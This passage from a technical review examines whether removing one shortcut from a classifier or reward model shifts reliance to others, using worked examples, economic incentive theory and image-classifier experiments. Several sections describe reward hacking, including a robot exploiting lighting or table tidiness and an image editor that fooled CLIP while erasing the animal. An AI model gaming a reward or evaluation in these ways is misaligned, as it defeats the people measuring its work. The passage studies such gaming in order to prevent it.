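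where the sums run over the shortcuts still in use, and "agreeing" means pointing to the correct label. The model gets the case right when $M$ is positive. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem: if the features err independently of one another, their log-odds add up, and logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly those log-odds as weights. To remove a shortcut, Alavi trains the model on edited examples in which that shortcut is random. Its weight falls to zero and the other weights stay where they were.

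The table gives the margins for the shirt-folding model when the shape reading is correct:

| Case | All features | Without table | Without light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Only the table misleads | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the light misleads | 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Both mislead | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The light's strength is 2.5 in both columns, and removing the table as a feature improves the worst case from −2 to −0.5. The removal can still introduce an error. When a badly folded shirt lies on an untidy table in bright light, the shape and the table together outweigh the light by one point, so the model correctly calls it a failure. Without the table feature, the light outweighs the shape by half a point, and the model calls it a success. An engineer who looked only at this case would wrongly conclude that the fix had made the model rely more on the light.

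Alavi proved that this holds generally. Removing a shortcut never lowers the worst margin, but it turns a correct case into an error if the shortcut favored the correct answer and the margin was no larger than the shortcut's strength. Here the margin was 1 and the shortcut's strength was 1.5, so removing it caused an error. The order of removal also matters. The model gets every case right once the true feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, so removing only the light is enough, but removing only the table is not.

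Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, measured how accuracy changes when a model loses a helpful shortcut. They trained a small network to predict from photographs whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the earring feature raised accuracy from 33.3% to 59.1% for people who wore earrings but no lipstick, and lowered it from 95.0% to 84.1% for people who wore both. Average accuracy dropped by one percentage point.

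To test whether the model relies more on the remaining shortcut or has only lost the support of the removed feature, an experimenter can change the remaining shortcut and measure the shift in the model's log-odds. In the shirt example, switching the light from agreeing to disagreeing moves the log-odds by 5 both before and after the table is removed. Counting changed predictions would wrongly suggest greater reliance, because the count rises more than fivefold although the model's weight on the light is the same. While the table is in use, switching the light changes the prediction only when the table also misleads, which is 18% of the time, but once the table is removed, it changes the prediction every time.

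The ratio of the light's effect on the log-odds to that of the cloth's shape is a safer measurement than the light's effect alone. Alavi also analysed noise-free training data, where gradient descent settles on the boundary that separates the two classes by the widest gap. If the overall size of that model's weights is fixed, removing a shortcut scales up the weights on all the remaining features by the same factor. For features with the same relative strengths as in the shirt example, that factor is 1.15. The light's effect on the log-odds would then rise by 15%, but so would the effect of the cloth's shape, leaving the ratio unchanged.

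Alavi checked the additive rule in simulations. Across 19,200 combinations of removed shortcuts and case types, accuracy moved in the predicted direction 99.4% of the time. But the rule depends on thorough removal. When Alavi edited only half of the training inputs, the shortcuts kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

Careless removal can also do harm. An automatic editor that changes the lighting may sometimes change the cloth too, so that the label no longer fits the picture. Suppose the engineer has removed the light and kept the table. If 10% of the edits reverse what the shape shows, the strength of the shape falls from 2 to 1.42, below the table's 1.5, and the model fails whenever the table misleads. By Alavi's formula, the model can tolerate such damage in up to 8.3% of edits. With both shortcuts removed, that limit rises to half. The model does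 rely relatively more on the table in this case, but because the edits weakened the true feature, not because the table replaced the light.

### Absorbed credit

Alavi's model assumes that the shortcuts' errors are independent. In practice, a well-kept laboratory may have both tidy tables and bright light, and a reward model can then use one in place of the other.

Suppose people rate photographs of shirts on a continuous scale, and the best linear prediction of their ratings is

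$$r = 0.5\,\text{table} + 0.2\,\text{light} + 0.3\,\text{fold}$$

with every feature standardised to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Tidiness and brightness correlate at 0.8, and the quality of the fold is uncorrelated with both. An engineer notices that the table is getting credit it doesn't deserve and refits the model without it.

Because the table correlates with the light, one can write the table as 0.8 times the light plus a remainder that has nothing to do with the light or the fold. Substituting this into the formula gives

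$$r = 0.6\,\text{light} + 0.3\,\text{fold} + 0.5\,\text{remainder}$$

The refitted model cannot see the remainder, so it treats that part as error. The weight on the light triples from 0.2 to 0.6. This is the standard formula for omitted-variable bias. A remaining feature's new weight is its old weight plus the removed feature's weight times the slope that links the two:

$$w'_{\text{light}} = w_{\text{light}} + d\,w_{\text{table}} = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

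Suppose a robot can spend one unit of effort on clearing the table, turning up a lamp or improving the fold. It clears the table under the original model, for a reward of 0.5, and turns up the lamp under the refitted model, for a reward of 0.6. Improving the fold would earn only 0.3 under both models, so the repair has replaced one exploit with another that has a slightly higher reward.

The engineer could instead fit the model with all three features and then set the table's weight to zero. The light's weight stays at 0.2 and the fold's at 0.3, so the robot works on the fold. Both procedures remove the table's influence, but only refitting reassigns its credit to the other features.

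Compared with the full model, refitting adds 0.09 to the mean squared error on ordinary photographs, while zeroing adds 0.25. An engineer who chose between them by test error would therefore choose refitting, which is the wrong choice because it sends the robot to the lamp.

The same problem arises when insurers or lenders are barred from using race, gender or age but use postcodes and credit scores that correlate with them. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a method that removes these proxy effects and predicts better than a model that excludes the contentious variables.

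Lamparth and colleagues proved a general version of the result for zeroing. If one uses linear regression to measure a reward model's reliance on a set of features, subtracting one feature's estimated contribution does not change the measured reliance on any other feature. The guarantee covers only the data used for the measurement, not the outputs that optimisation later produces.

Credit can also move between features for a reason unrelated to the correlation between human ratings and shortcuts. Khani and Liang studied models with more features than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. They proved that in this setting, removing one spurious feature increases the weight on another if the two are positively correlated in the training data. The weight doesn't change if they are uncorrelated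 in that data.

Their smallest example has a single training case, in which one true feature and two spurious features all equal 1 and the target is 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights gives each feature a weight of 2/3. Removing one spurious feature raises the weights of the true feature and the remaining spurious feature to 1 each, so the ratio between them is unchanged.

Removing a spurious feature changes predictions on new cases that vary in ways the training case did not. In Khani and Liang's example, two other true features should each have a weight of 2. The spurious features are built partly from these true features, so the model gives each true feature an implied weight of −2. After the removal, the first feature's implied weight moves to −3 and the second's to 0. Predictions therefore get worse for groups that vary mainly in the first feature and better for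 those that vary mainly in the second.

A test on photographs found a small effect in the same direction. Khani and Liang trained the lipstick network with and without hair colour as an extra input, then measured how much accuracy fell under the most damaging change to each photograph's earrings input. It fell by 15.4 points with hair colour and 16.8 without it. For people who wore only earrings, accuracy dropped from 37.0% to 33.3%. Each network learned from only 1,000 labelled photographs, the kind of shortage the theory requires.

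More data should fix this form of absorbed credit, because enough examples determine the true features' weights. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, Khani and Liang found that the accuracy gap between models with and without the spurious feature narrowed as the training set grew. But more photographs of shirts would not help the refitted reward model. Human ratings in that example actually vary with the table, so the light still helps predict them no matter how many examples there are.

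A weight of zero also doesn't prove that a feature's influence has gone. Khani and Liang used a full model, with the spurious feature, to label a large set of unlabelled examples, then trained a second model on those labels without the feature. In their linear setting, the second model reproduced the first one's predictions exactly because it had learned to reconstruct the missing feature from the others. This suited their purpose, since nobody could change the second model's predictions by tampering with the spurious input alone. But a reward model repaired in this way would give every output the same score as before.

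### Redistributed behaviour

A policy can change its behaviour even if the reward model's view of every remaining feature is fixed. The four-outcome example shows this most simply. Suppose an engineer corrects the score of look-alike A, the more common of the two failures that resemble success, from 0.7 to 0.1, the score of a plain failure, and trains again at $\beta = 0.5$:

| Outcome | Before | After | Ratio |
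|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 42.0% | 47.8% | 1.14 |
| Look-alike A | 17.2% | 5.9% | 0.34 |
| Look-alike B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 1.14 |
| Plain failure | 33.7% | 38.3% | 1.14 |

The correction has made B more common, as a controlled comparison would show, but B is no more attractive relative to success than before. The shares must add up to one, so the probability lost by A is divided among the other outcomes in proportion to their previous shares. Look-alikes as a whole have fallen from 24% of attempts to 14%.

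The correction also raises B's peak under further optimisation from 7.2% of attempts to 8.6%. B starts to shrink when the policy's average score reaches 0.6, and the average takes longer to reach that point without A's high scores.

Proportional changes can look alarming when an exploit is rare. In the harsher version of the example, A scores 0.9 and has displaced most successes at $\beta = 0.05$. Correcting A raises B nearly fivefold, from 0.10% to 0.46% of attempts, but success rises by the same factor, from 21% to over 99%. An experimenter should therefore report the ratio of the other exploit to success, along with the raw count. If the ratio is stable, the policy has only redistributed A's share proportionally among the other outcomes. If B rises by a larger factor than success, something else has changed, such as B's own score.

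These outcomes exclude one another, because an attempt that ends in A cannot also end in B. Features such as tidiness and brightness can occur together. For these, Lamparth and colleagues give a formula for the case where the reference policy's features follow bell curves with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the score is a weighted sum with weights $c$. The optimised policy's average features are

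$$\bar\phi = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma c$$

so a feature's average depends on its own weight and on the weights of everything that tends to come with it. The table applies the formula to the shirt-folding robot at $\beta = 1$. It shows how bright the optimised policy makes the scene, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average:

| Correlation of table and light in the reference policy | Full model | Refitted without table | Table's weight zeroed |
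|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In the top row, the robot can adjust the table and the light separately, and the result matches the example with one unit of effort. Refitting triples the brightness, while zeroing leaves it unchanged.

With a correlation of 0.8, refitting makes the reward model rely three times as heavily on light but does not change how bright the robot makes the scene. Before refitting, the robot produced bright scenes as a by-product of tidy tables, and it now produces the same brightness because light itself is rewarded. A study would therefore report relocation if it measured only the reward model, but not if it measured only the policy.

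The bottom row shows the reverse case, in which tidying the table tends to make the scene darker, perhaps because the robot's lamp takes up space on it. The full model's reward for tidiness therefore kept the brightness down. Setting the weight on tidiness to zero raises the average brightness from −0.2 to 0.2, although the reward for light has not changed.

In Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment, answers became shorter and more confident. They subtracted the penalty from the score of a fixed reward model and never refitted it, so the model cannot have shifted credit from length to other features. The rise in confidence must have come from the policy's behaviour. They plausibly suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score the absence of hedging as confidence.

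Their formal definition of substitution is broader than relocation as used here, because it counts any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. By that definition, zeroing the table's weight in the middle row would count as a redirection, even though the robot produces less of both shortcuts.

### Effort, cost and gaming

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the same problem in employees, using a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In its main example, a teacher who receives a bonus for test scores in basic skills may neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

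Whether a reward for one task draws effort away from another depends on the worker's costs. Let $C(t_1,t_2)$ be the cost of putting effort $t_1$ into the first task and $t_2$ into the second, and let $C_{12}$ be the amount by which an extra unit of one raises the marginal cost of the other. The tasks are substitutes if $C_{12}$ is positive, as when both use up the same hours, and complements if it is negative, so that work on one makes the other easier. The worker adds effort to each task until its marginal cost equals its reward.

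The shirt-folding robot can illustrate this too. Suppose clearing the table pays 0.5 per unit, turning up the lamp pays 0.4, and the cost is

$$C = \tfrac12 t_1^2 + \tfrac12 t_2^2 + c\,t_1 t_2$$

so that $C_{12} = c$. With $c = 0.5$, the robot puts 0.4 units into the table and 0.2 into the lamp. If the engineer stops paying for the table, effort on the lamp doubles to 0.4. With $c = 0$, the lamp gets 0.4 both before and after. With $c = -0.5$, removing the reward for the table reduces effort on the lamp from 0.87 to 0.53. The reward for the lamp never changes, so all of the difference comes from the cost.

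A KL penalty works this way. The penalty is larger when the policy combines features that the reference policy seldom shows together, which makes those features substitutes. That is why, when the table and light were negatively correlated, removing the reward for the table led to more light.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used this reasoning to derive the best bonus for a measurable task when the other task is valuable but cannot be measured:

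$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the marginal benefits of the two tasks to the employer, $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk, $\sigma_1^2$ is the measurement noise, and $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly each task's own marginal cost rises. The numerator subtracts the harm done to the unmeasured task. If the tasks are strong enough substitutes and the unmeasured one is valuable enough, the best bonus is zero or negative.

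They apply this to building contractors. A homeowner can measure whether a job finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and time spent on punctuality comes entirely at its expense, any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor stop paying attention to detail. A fixed payment is then best, provided the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is to leave the reference policy unoptimised, which makes sense only if it is already fairly good.

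A designer can thus encourage a task either by rewarding it or by no longer rewarding the tasks that compete with it. Removing an exploited feature does the second, so it encourages every activity that competes with exploiting that feature, including honest work.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) restated the model for AI agents with a fixed budget of effort. Quality $i$ has a true value $w_i$ and earns $r_i$ from the evaluation, or nothing if the evaluation doesn't cover it. The agent acts on a weighted average of the two, $\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$, where $\lambda$ measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Their distortion index is $D_i = \tilde w_i / w_i$. They proved that qualities outside the evaluation share the lowest index and never get more effort than they should.

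They also claim that a covered quality gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1, but that isn't always true, because the qualities share one effort budget. Suppose three qualities matter equally, quality grows with the square root of effort, and the indices are 5, 1.1 and 0.5. Effort is then proportional to the square of the index, so the shares are 94.5%, 4.6% and 0.9%. The second quality gets far less than the ideal share of one third, even though its index is above 1.

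Reducing the index of the largest distortion from 5 to 1 changes the shares to 41%, 49% and 10%. The quality with an index of 1.1, which had received too little effort, now gets too much. An auditor would see a new exploit appear immediately after the repair, although this quality was overvalued from the start. As in the four-outcome example, the shares of the other two qualities grew by the same factor, here about 11.

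Wang and Huang say their theorem explains why new kinds of gaming tend to follow fixes. But the theorem compares an agent's effort with the ideal under one fixed evaluation, and does not predict what happens after a fix. The worked example shows that the framework can produce a fix followed by new gaming, but only for particular weights.

### Which scoring rules reward honest work

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) establishes when an engineer can prevent gaming by changing the weights on existing features and when no choice of weights will prevent it.

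In their classroom example, a teacher grades pupils on a test and on homework. A pupil can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark only.

Removing one exploited feature can move all the effort to another exploit. If homework counts for 80% of a pupil's grade and a test for the rest, an hour of copying homework might add 2.4 points to the grade, an hour of studying 2, and an hour of cheating on the test 0.6, so the pupil copies. If the teacher discovers this and drops homework from the grade, an hour of studying still adds 2 points, but an hour of cheating now adds 3, so the pupil cheats.

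With equal weights on the two marks, the pupil would have studied, because studying would have been worth 2 points and each kind of gaming 1.5. Homework could be gamed, but counting it made studying worthwhile, because only studying raised both marks. More generally, the pupil studies as long as neither mark counts for more than two-thirds of the grade.

No choice of weights helps if gaming takes too little time. Suppose an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each mark. The pupil can replace that hour with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and use the remaining 20 minutes to raise them further. Any grading scheme that gives credit for higher marks will reward this swap.

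Kleinberg and Raghavan define an activity's substitutability as the smallest total effort, spent on any mix of activities, that matches or beats one unit of effort on that activity on every feature. It cannot exceed 1, since the mix can be the activity itself. If it is below 1, no scoring rule that rewards higher features can make a rational agent put any effort into the activity. If it equals 1, some weighted sum of the features will make the agent put all of its effort there. Whether such a rule exists depends only on the rates at which activities can replace one another, not on the agent's budget or on how quickly the returns to each feature diminish. So if no weighted sum works, a more elaborate scoring formula won't either, and the evaluator needs a new measurement or a way to make gaming take more effort.

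The theorem assumes that the agent responds optimally and that the evaluator knows the exchange rates. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the first assumption by studying agents who may not fully understand the scoring rule or how one feature affects another. Such agents are closer to a policy in training, which learns about its reward only from the outputs it has tried. It may keep "studying" for a long time under a rule that favours cheating, or fail to discover the reward for honest work under a rule that favours honesty.

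### When nothing should relocate

Losing the support of one shortcut does not change how much the model relies on its remaining features, as long as the shortcuts err independently and the edits remove that shortcut without damaging anything else. The loss also causes no new errors in cases where the margin is larger than the strength of the removed shortcut.

Refitting a model without one feature changes the other weights only if the remaining features help predict the removed one. If tidiness and brightness were uncorrelated, refitting without table tidiness would leave the weight on brightness at 0.2. Refitting can also shift weight to the feature that should have it. If tidiness had a correlation of 0.8 with fold quality and none with brightness, refitting would raise the weight on fold quality from 0.3 to 0.7. An engineer can check this before refitting by regressing the feature to be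 removed on the others to see which of them predict it.

Lamparth and colleagues proved an exact condition for the policy's behaviour in their bell-curve setting. Removing the reward for one feature does not change the policy's average for another if that other feature varies independently of all the rest in the reference policy and contributes a separate term to the score. Mutually exclusive outcomes cannot meet this condition, because making one less likely leaves more probability for the others. Under a KL penalty, however, an exploit that the reference policy never produces will stay at zero probability, however the rest of the score changes.

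Removing an exploit doesn't shift effort to other activities if they don't compete with it for the same resources ($C_{12} = 0$). If they do compete, removing it can still shift effort to honest work, provided that honest work earns more reward for the same effort than any remaining way of gaming the score.

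## Does removing one shortcut from a classifier increase its use of others?

Experimenters can test these predictions directly in image classifiers by planting shortcuts in photographs, removing one, and measuring how the model responds to the rest. A classifier has no policy, so these experiments show what a learned scorer relies on but cannot show reward hacking or redistributed behaviour. Lost support and absorbed credit can still occur in a classifier.

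### Two planted shortcuts

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show systematically that fixing one shortcut can worsen a classifier's errors on another. Each image in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background, with a second object to the car's right. The classifier has to decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan or hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck or van. The background is either urban (e.g. an alley or crosswalk) or rural (e.g. a forest road or field road), and the second object is also either urban (e.g. a fire hydrant or stop sign) or rural (e.g. a cow or horse).

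In the training images, the background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both cues therefore match in 90.25% of images, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set contains every combination equally often.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the training mix of combinations, and the gap between that and accuracy on images where one or both cues mislead. The table gives some of their results. SUBG discards images until every labelled combination is equally common. DI (domain-independent training) fits a separate output layer for each value of the labelled shortcut and combines them.

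| Training method | Accuracy on training mix | Gap: background misleads | Gap: object misleads | Gap: both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| SUBG, object labels | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| SUBG, background labels | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| SUBG, both labels | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| DI, object labels | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
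| DI, background labels | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| DI, both labels | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

The standard classifier was nearly perfect on the usual mix, but classified only 28% of images correctly when both cues were misleading. Balancing on the object alone closed the object gap but made the background gap about four times as wide. Two other methods that use shortcut labels followed the same pattern. In all eight runs with labels for only one shortcut, the gap for the labelled shortcut narrowed and the other widened. With labels for both shortcuts, neither gap widened, but accuracy on the usual mix fell to between 71% and 92%.

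Methods that try to find the shortcuts without labels had a similar problem. EIIL, for example, splits the training images using an early version of the network's predictions, then trains for good performance on both parts. With an early network from the first pass through the data, EIIL narrowed the background gap to 4.2 points but widened the object gap to 24.7. With one from the second pass, it narrowed the object gap to 6.8 points but widened the background gap to 21.5. The results differed because the network learns the background first. After one pass, its predictions matched the background on 83% of balanced validation images and the object on 61%. After two passes, they matched each on about 71%.

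### Greater reliance or lost support?

Alavi proposed that the gaps in UrbanCars widen because the classifier loses the removed shortcut's support, not because it relies more on the remaining one. The published figures allow a rough check. On images with misleading backgrounds, the standard classifier that Li and colleagues compared with the object-label methods was 82% accurate when the object pointed to the right class and 29% when it pointed to the wrong one. If the classifier stopped using the object and nothing else changed, then under the additive rule both accuracies should move to their midpoint in log-odds, about 58%. DI with object labels reached 58.1% and 58.4%, so lost support alone could explain its wider background gap. For DI with background labels, the same calculation gives 62%. The measured accuracies were higher, at 68% and 70%, so they show no sign of greater reliance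 on the object.

SUBG with object labels did much worse than lost support would predict, at 33% and 31%. One likely reason is that it discards so much data. Only 5% of each class had the uncommon object, so balancing leaves about 800 of the 8,000 training images. The network has far fewer cars to learn from, while the background still matches the label 95% of the time. It may well have come to rely more on the background relative to the car, but a control run on 800 randomly chosen images would be needed to separate the effect of balancing from that of a smaller dataset. The 60.2-point gap, though the most striking figure in the study, is therefore probably the least suitable for measuring relocation.

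Lost support can't explain the results of another run, which used CutMix, a general training technique that pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. CutMix narrowed the object gap from 11.2 to 4.8 points but widened the background gap from 15.3 to 45.0. Accuracy when both cues mislead fell from 28% to 10%. If the classifier had only stopped using the object, it should have improved on those images, because the object was pushing it towards the wrong answer. CutMix therefore seems to have made the network rely more on the background relative to the car, perhaps because background fills most of each pasted rectangle. But CutMix wasn't designed to remove the object shortcut, so this increase didn't result from a targeted removal.

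Alavi also rebuilt UrbanCars and measured reliance more directly, by swapping the background or the object and counting changed predictions. JTT, a method that gives extra weight to images an early network gets wrong, narrowed the background gap from 8.3 points to 1.2 but widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4. However, the share of predictions that changed when the object was swapped fell from 18.0% to 13.7%. Losing support from the background tends to raise this share even when reliance on the object stays the same, so the fall is good evidence against greater reliance on the object. Accuracy on images where both cues were misleading also improved greatly.

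Standard training lost 8.3 points on misleading backgrounds in Alavi's rebuild and 15.3 in the original. That 7-point gap gives a rough idea of the noise, so a difference of two or three points between methods in the original table is weak evidence that one is better.

### Much smaller changes on ordinary photographs

Li and colleagues also studied ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They noticed that many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and that classifiers had learned to associate it with cartons. When they put a transparent watermark on every test image, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points.

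The watermark shortcut came from ordinary web images, so it is stronger evidence than the pasted cars that multiple shortcuts occur in practice. The evidence that repairing one shortcut makes another worse is weaker. In these comparisons, Li and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer. One of their measures of the watermark's influence was how much accuracy on cartons rose when every image had a watermark. It rose 30 points with standard training and 36 points after retraining on images with altered textures, and they count the larger rise as an amplified shortcut.

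ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so each carton image is worth two points, and the increase from 30 to 36 points amounts to three images. Retraining on altered backgrounds also raised the carton figure from 30 to 36 points, but the loss from the watermark over all 1,000 classes shrank slightly, from 25.4 to 25.0 points.

Removing the watermark shortcut gives a clearer test because the repair was large. Training on randomly watermarked images cut the loss from watermarks from 25.4 points to 5.8. The network's use of other shortcuts barely changed, with the loss from changing backgrounds moving from 5.19 to 5.34 points and the loss from changing textures from 69.4 to 69.3. However, only a new last layer was trained and the rest of the network was frozen, so it had less room to change than a network trained from scratch.

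Li and colleagues found larger shifts when they compared models with different pretraining. One model trained on 3.6 billion images lost far less accuracy on drawings and other renditions than a standard model of the same design, but its background gap was 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the standard model. The two models differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't show that the improvement on renditions caused the wider background gap.

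*MiMu* (2025) reports an experiment that adds a shortcut instead of removing one. Models trained with a background shortcut generalised worst, and models trained with a watermark shortcut did better. With both shortcuts present, performance fell in between, which the paper interprets as reduced reliance on the background. If that is right, the model divides its reliance between the two shortcuts, and removing the watermark would make it rely more on the background. But overall performance can't confirm this, because it could also fall in between if the model relied on the background as much as before and the watermark outweighed it on some images.

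### Four and eight shortcuts

Alavi tested the lost-support explanation in networks by planting four shortcuts in small pictures of cats and dogs: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each shortcut matched the animal 95% of the time. Alavi ran five random seeds for each of the 16 possible sets of removed shortcuts, and tested every network on all 16 combinations of misleading cues.

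With no cues removed, the classifier's accuracy was 99.2% on the usual mix of examples and zero when all four cues were misleading. Removing all four raised worst-case accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Removing only some of the cues often lowered accuracy in some cases. When the newly removed cue had been helpful and another cue was still misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

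The additive rule correctly predicted the direction of 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in accuracy. In a more demanding test, Alavi predicted the size of the changes by measuring how much the cue contributed to the network's score on each image and subtracting only that contribution. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.85. Lost support therefore explains about 72% of the variation, so changes in reliance could explain only a smaller part.

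Accuracy was predicted to stay the same on images whose misleading cues had all been removed already, but it fell by 8.5 points, mostly when the last cue was removed. Some of these animals are hard to recognise, and the remaining helpful cues had been helping the classifier label them correctly. Removing those cues lowers accuracy even if the classifier then uses exactly the right feature.

A second experiment removed four of eight shortcuts. When the only misleading cues came from the remaining four, the removal lowered average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy fell significantly for 11 of the 15 combinations of those cues and improved for none. When all eight shortcuts were misleading, accuracy stayed at zero.

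Redundancy made the shortcuts hard to detect. Randomising any one of the eight changed at most 1.3% of the standard network's predictions, because the other seven outweighed it. Searching for changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five seeds, while searching for changes in the underlying score found all eight in every seed. An engineer who searched for changed predictions, removed several shortcuts by other means and then searched again could mistake an old shortcut for a new one.

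Alavi repeated the test on photographs of birds, which the classifier had to sort into waterbirds and landbirds. The background matched the type of bird 95% of the time, and a photo agency's watermark matched it 90% of the time. The standard network got 91.9% right when only the background was misleading, 97.3% when only the watermark was, and 66.5% when both were. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy on photos with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and removing the watermark shortcut lowered accuracy on photos with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%.

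Worst-case accuracy rose to 93.4% without the background shortcut, 85.8% without the watermark shortcut and 98.2% without either. The halfway calculation from UrbanCars predicts 89% and 83% for the first two, so both results are somewhat better than losing the removed shortcut's support alone would give. The networks did not start to rely more on the remaining shortcut relative to the bird.

An engineer may not need to remove every shortcut. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) starts from a large set of extra labels, only some of which mark real shortcuts, and searches for a small set whose removal is sufficient. The eight-shortcut experiment shows that it is risky to stop removing shortcuts too early, but the bird results show that removing the stronger of two shortcuts can achieve most of the gain.

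### Flawed repairs

One repair tested on the bird photographs did increase the classifier's relative use of another shortcut. To remove the background as a shortcut, Alavi pasted each bird onto a random scene. In some runs, Alavi swapped in a bird of the other class in a small share of these edits and kept the old label, to imitate the mistakes of an automatic image editor.

With 5% of such mistakes, worst-case accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, slightly below the 66.5% of an unrepaired network. When Alavi tested the networks on swapped birds, the share of predictions that followed the bird dropped from 90% to 18%. The mistakes had made the bird a less reliable predictor of the label during training, while the watermark still agreed with the label.

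The theory originally put the tolerable share of mistakes at 10%. Alavi recalculated it as 3% to account for waterbirds making up only about a fifth of the images. The new figure fits the result better, but Alavi calculated it after the result was known. The network tolerated more mistakes when both shortcuts were removed, because there was no watermark left for it to use instead. The runs differed only in the quality of the edits, so the damaged edits caused the shift, not the removal of the background.

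### An optimiser set against an image classifier

In another experiment, Alavi trained something like a policy against a classifier. A neural network learned to edit pictures of cats and dogs to change the target classifier's predictions. CLIP, a second classifier that scores how well an image fits a text description, still had to give the true animal a probability of at least 50%. The editor was meant to discover shortcuts by changing only irrelevant features, such as the border.

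The editor replaced between 70% and 99% of the picture with stripes and a green texture that hardly depended on the original image. CLIP still accepted about three-quarters of these edits, with probabilities of 53% to 60%, just above the threshold. An audit that compared the edited pixels with the original animal found that the cat or dog was gone. Across all the editors in the final tests, CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that the audit marked as altering the animal, and 92% in the corresponding test with birds.

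This is reward hacking, because the editor scored well on a learned measure but failed according to the audit, which was not used to train it. It is less clear whether a spurious feature from CLIP's training data was responsible, since stripes and green texture may be very different from anything CLIP had learned to judge.

The editors also exploited a second part of their reward, a bonus for edits unlike those of earlier editors. After the first round, they collected it by making changes too small to matter. Removing the bonus let the search continue for more rounds, but most of the edits it found still damaged the animal. Alavi then combined a stricter version of CLIP, a bonus that required a real effect, and a ban on synthetic patterns. The editors that passed now rarely altered the animal, but few passed, and they did not make the classifier more robust. Because Alavi made these changes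 together, the result can't show whether closing one exploit increased another.

### Medical images

Classifiers of medical scans can use many shortcuts. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes models for diagnosing pneumonia or dementia that relied on hospital identifiers or image quality. A hospital that treats sicker patients may also use a particular scanner, so several irrelevant features can accompany the same diagnosis.

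Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ways of removing one shortcut feature. They used about 100,000 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. They also used retinal scans with an artificial shortcut, and handwritten digits whose stroke thickness correlated with the digit.

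Most of the methods split the network's internal representation into two parts, $z_1$ for the diagnosis and $z_2$ for the shortcut, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} + \lambda D(z_1, z_2)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the average classification error on the two tasks, $D$ measures the dependence between the parts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty works, the diagnostic part contains little information about sex. The choice of $D$ matters. One option, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the overall distributions of the two parts, and it is close to zero even if they are identical copies and therefore completely dependent.

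The methods improved classification when the shortcut was strongly correlated with the diagnosis in training. Combining a dependence penalty with rebalanced data worked best. Müller and Berens also found differences in the internal representations that accuracy did not reveal, so a classifier can pass an accuracy test while still having access to information about the shortcut.

The experiments tested one shortcut at a time, so they do not show whether a network that no longer uses sex as a shortcut relies more on another feature, such as the scanner.

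### When a penalty increases reliance on a shortcut

Regularisation is a milder alternative to removing a shortcut. It penalises large weights, which aims to push the weights of features the model doesn't need towards zero. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) examine when this works. They assume that an expert can list some true causes of the outcome. The model's other inputs are a mixture of unlisted causes and shortcuts, and the penalty falls mainly on that mixture.

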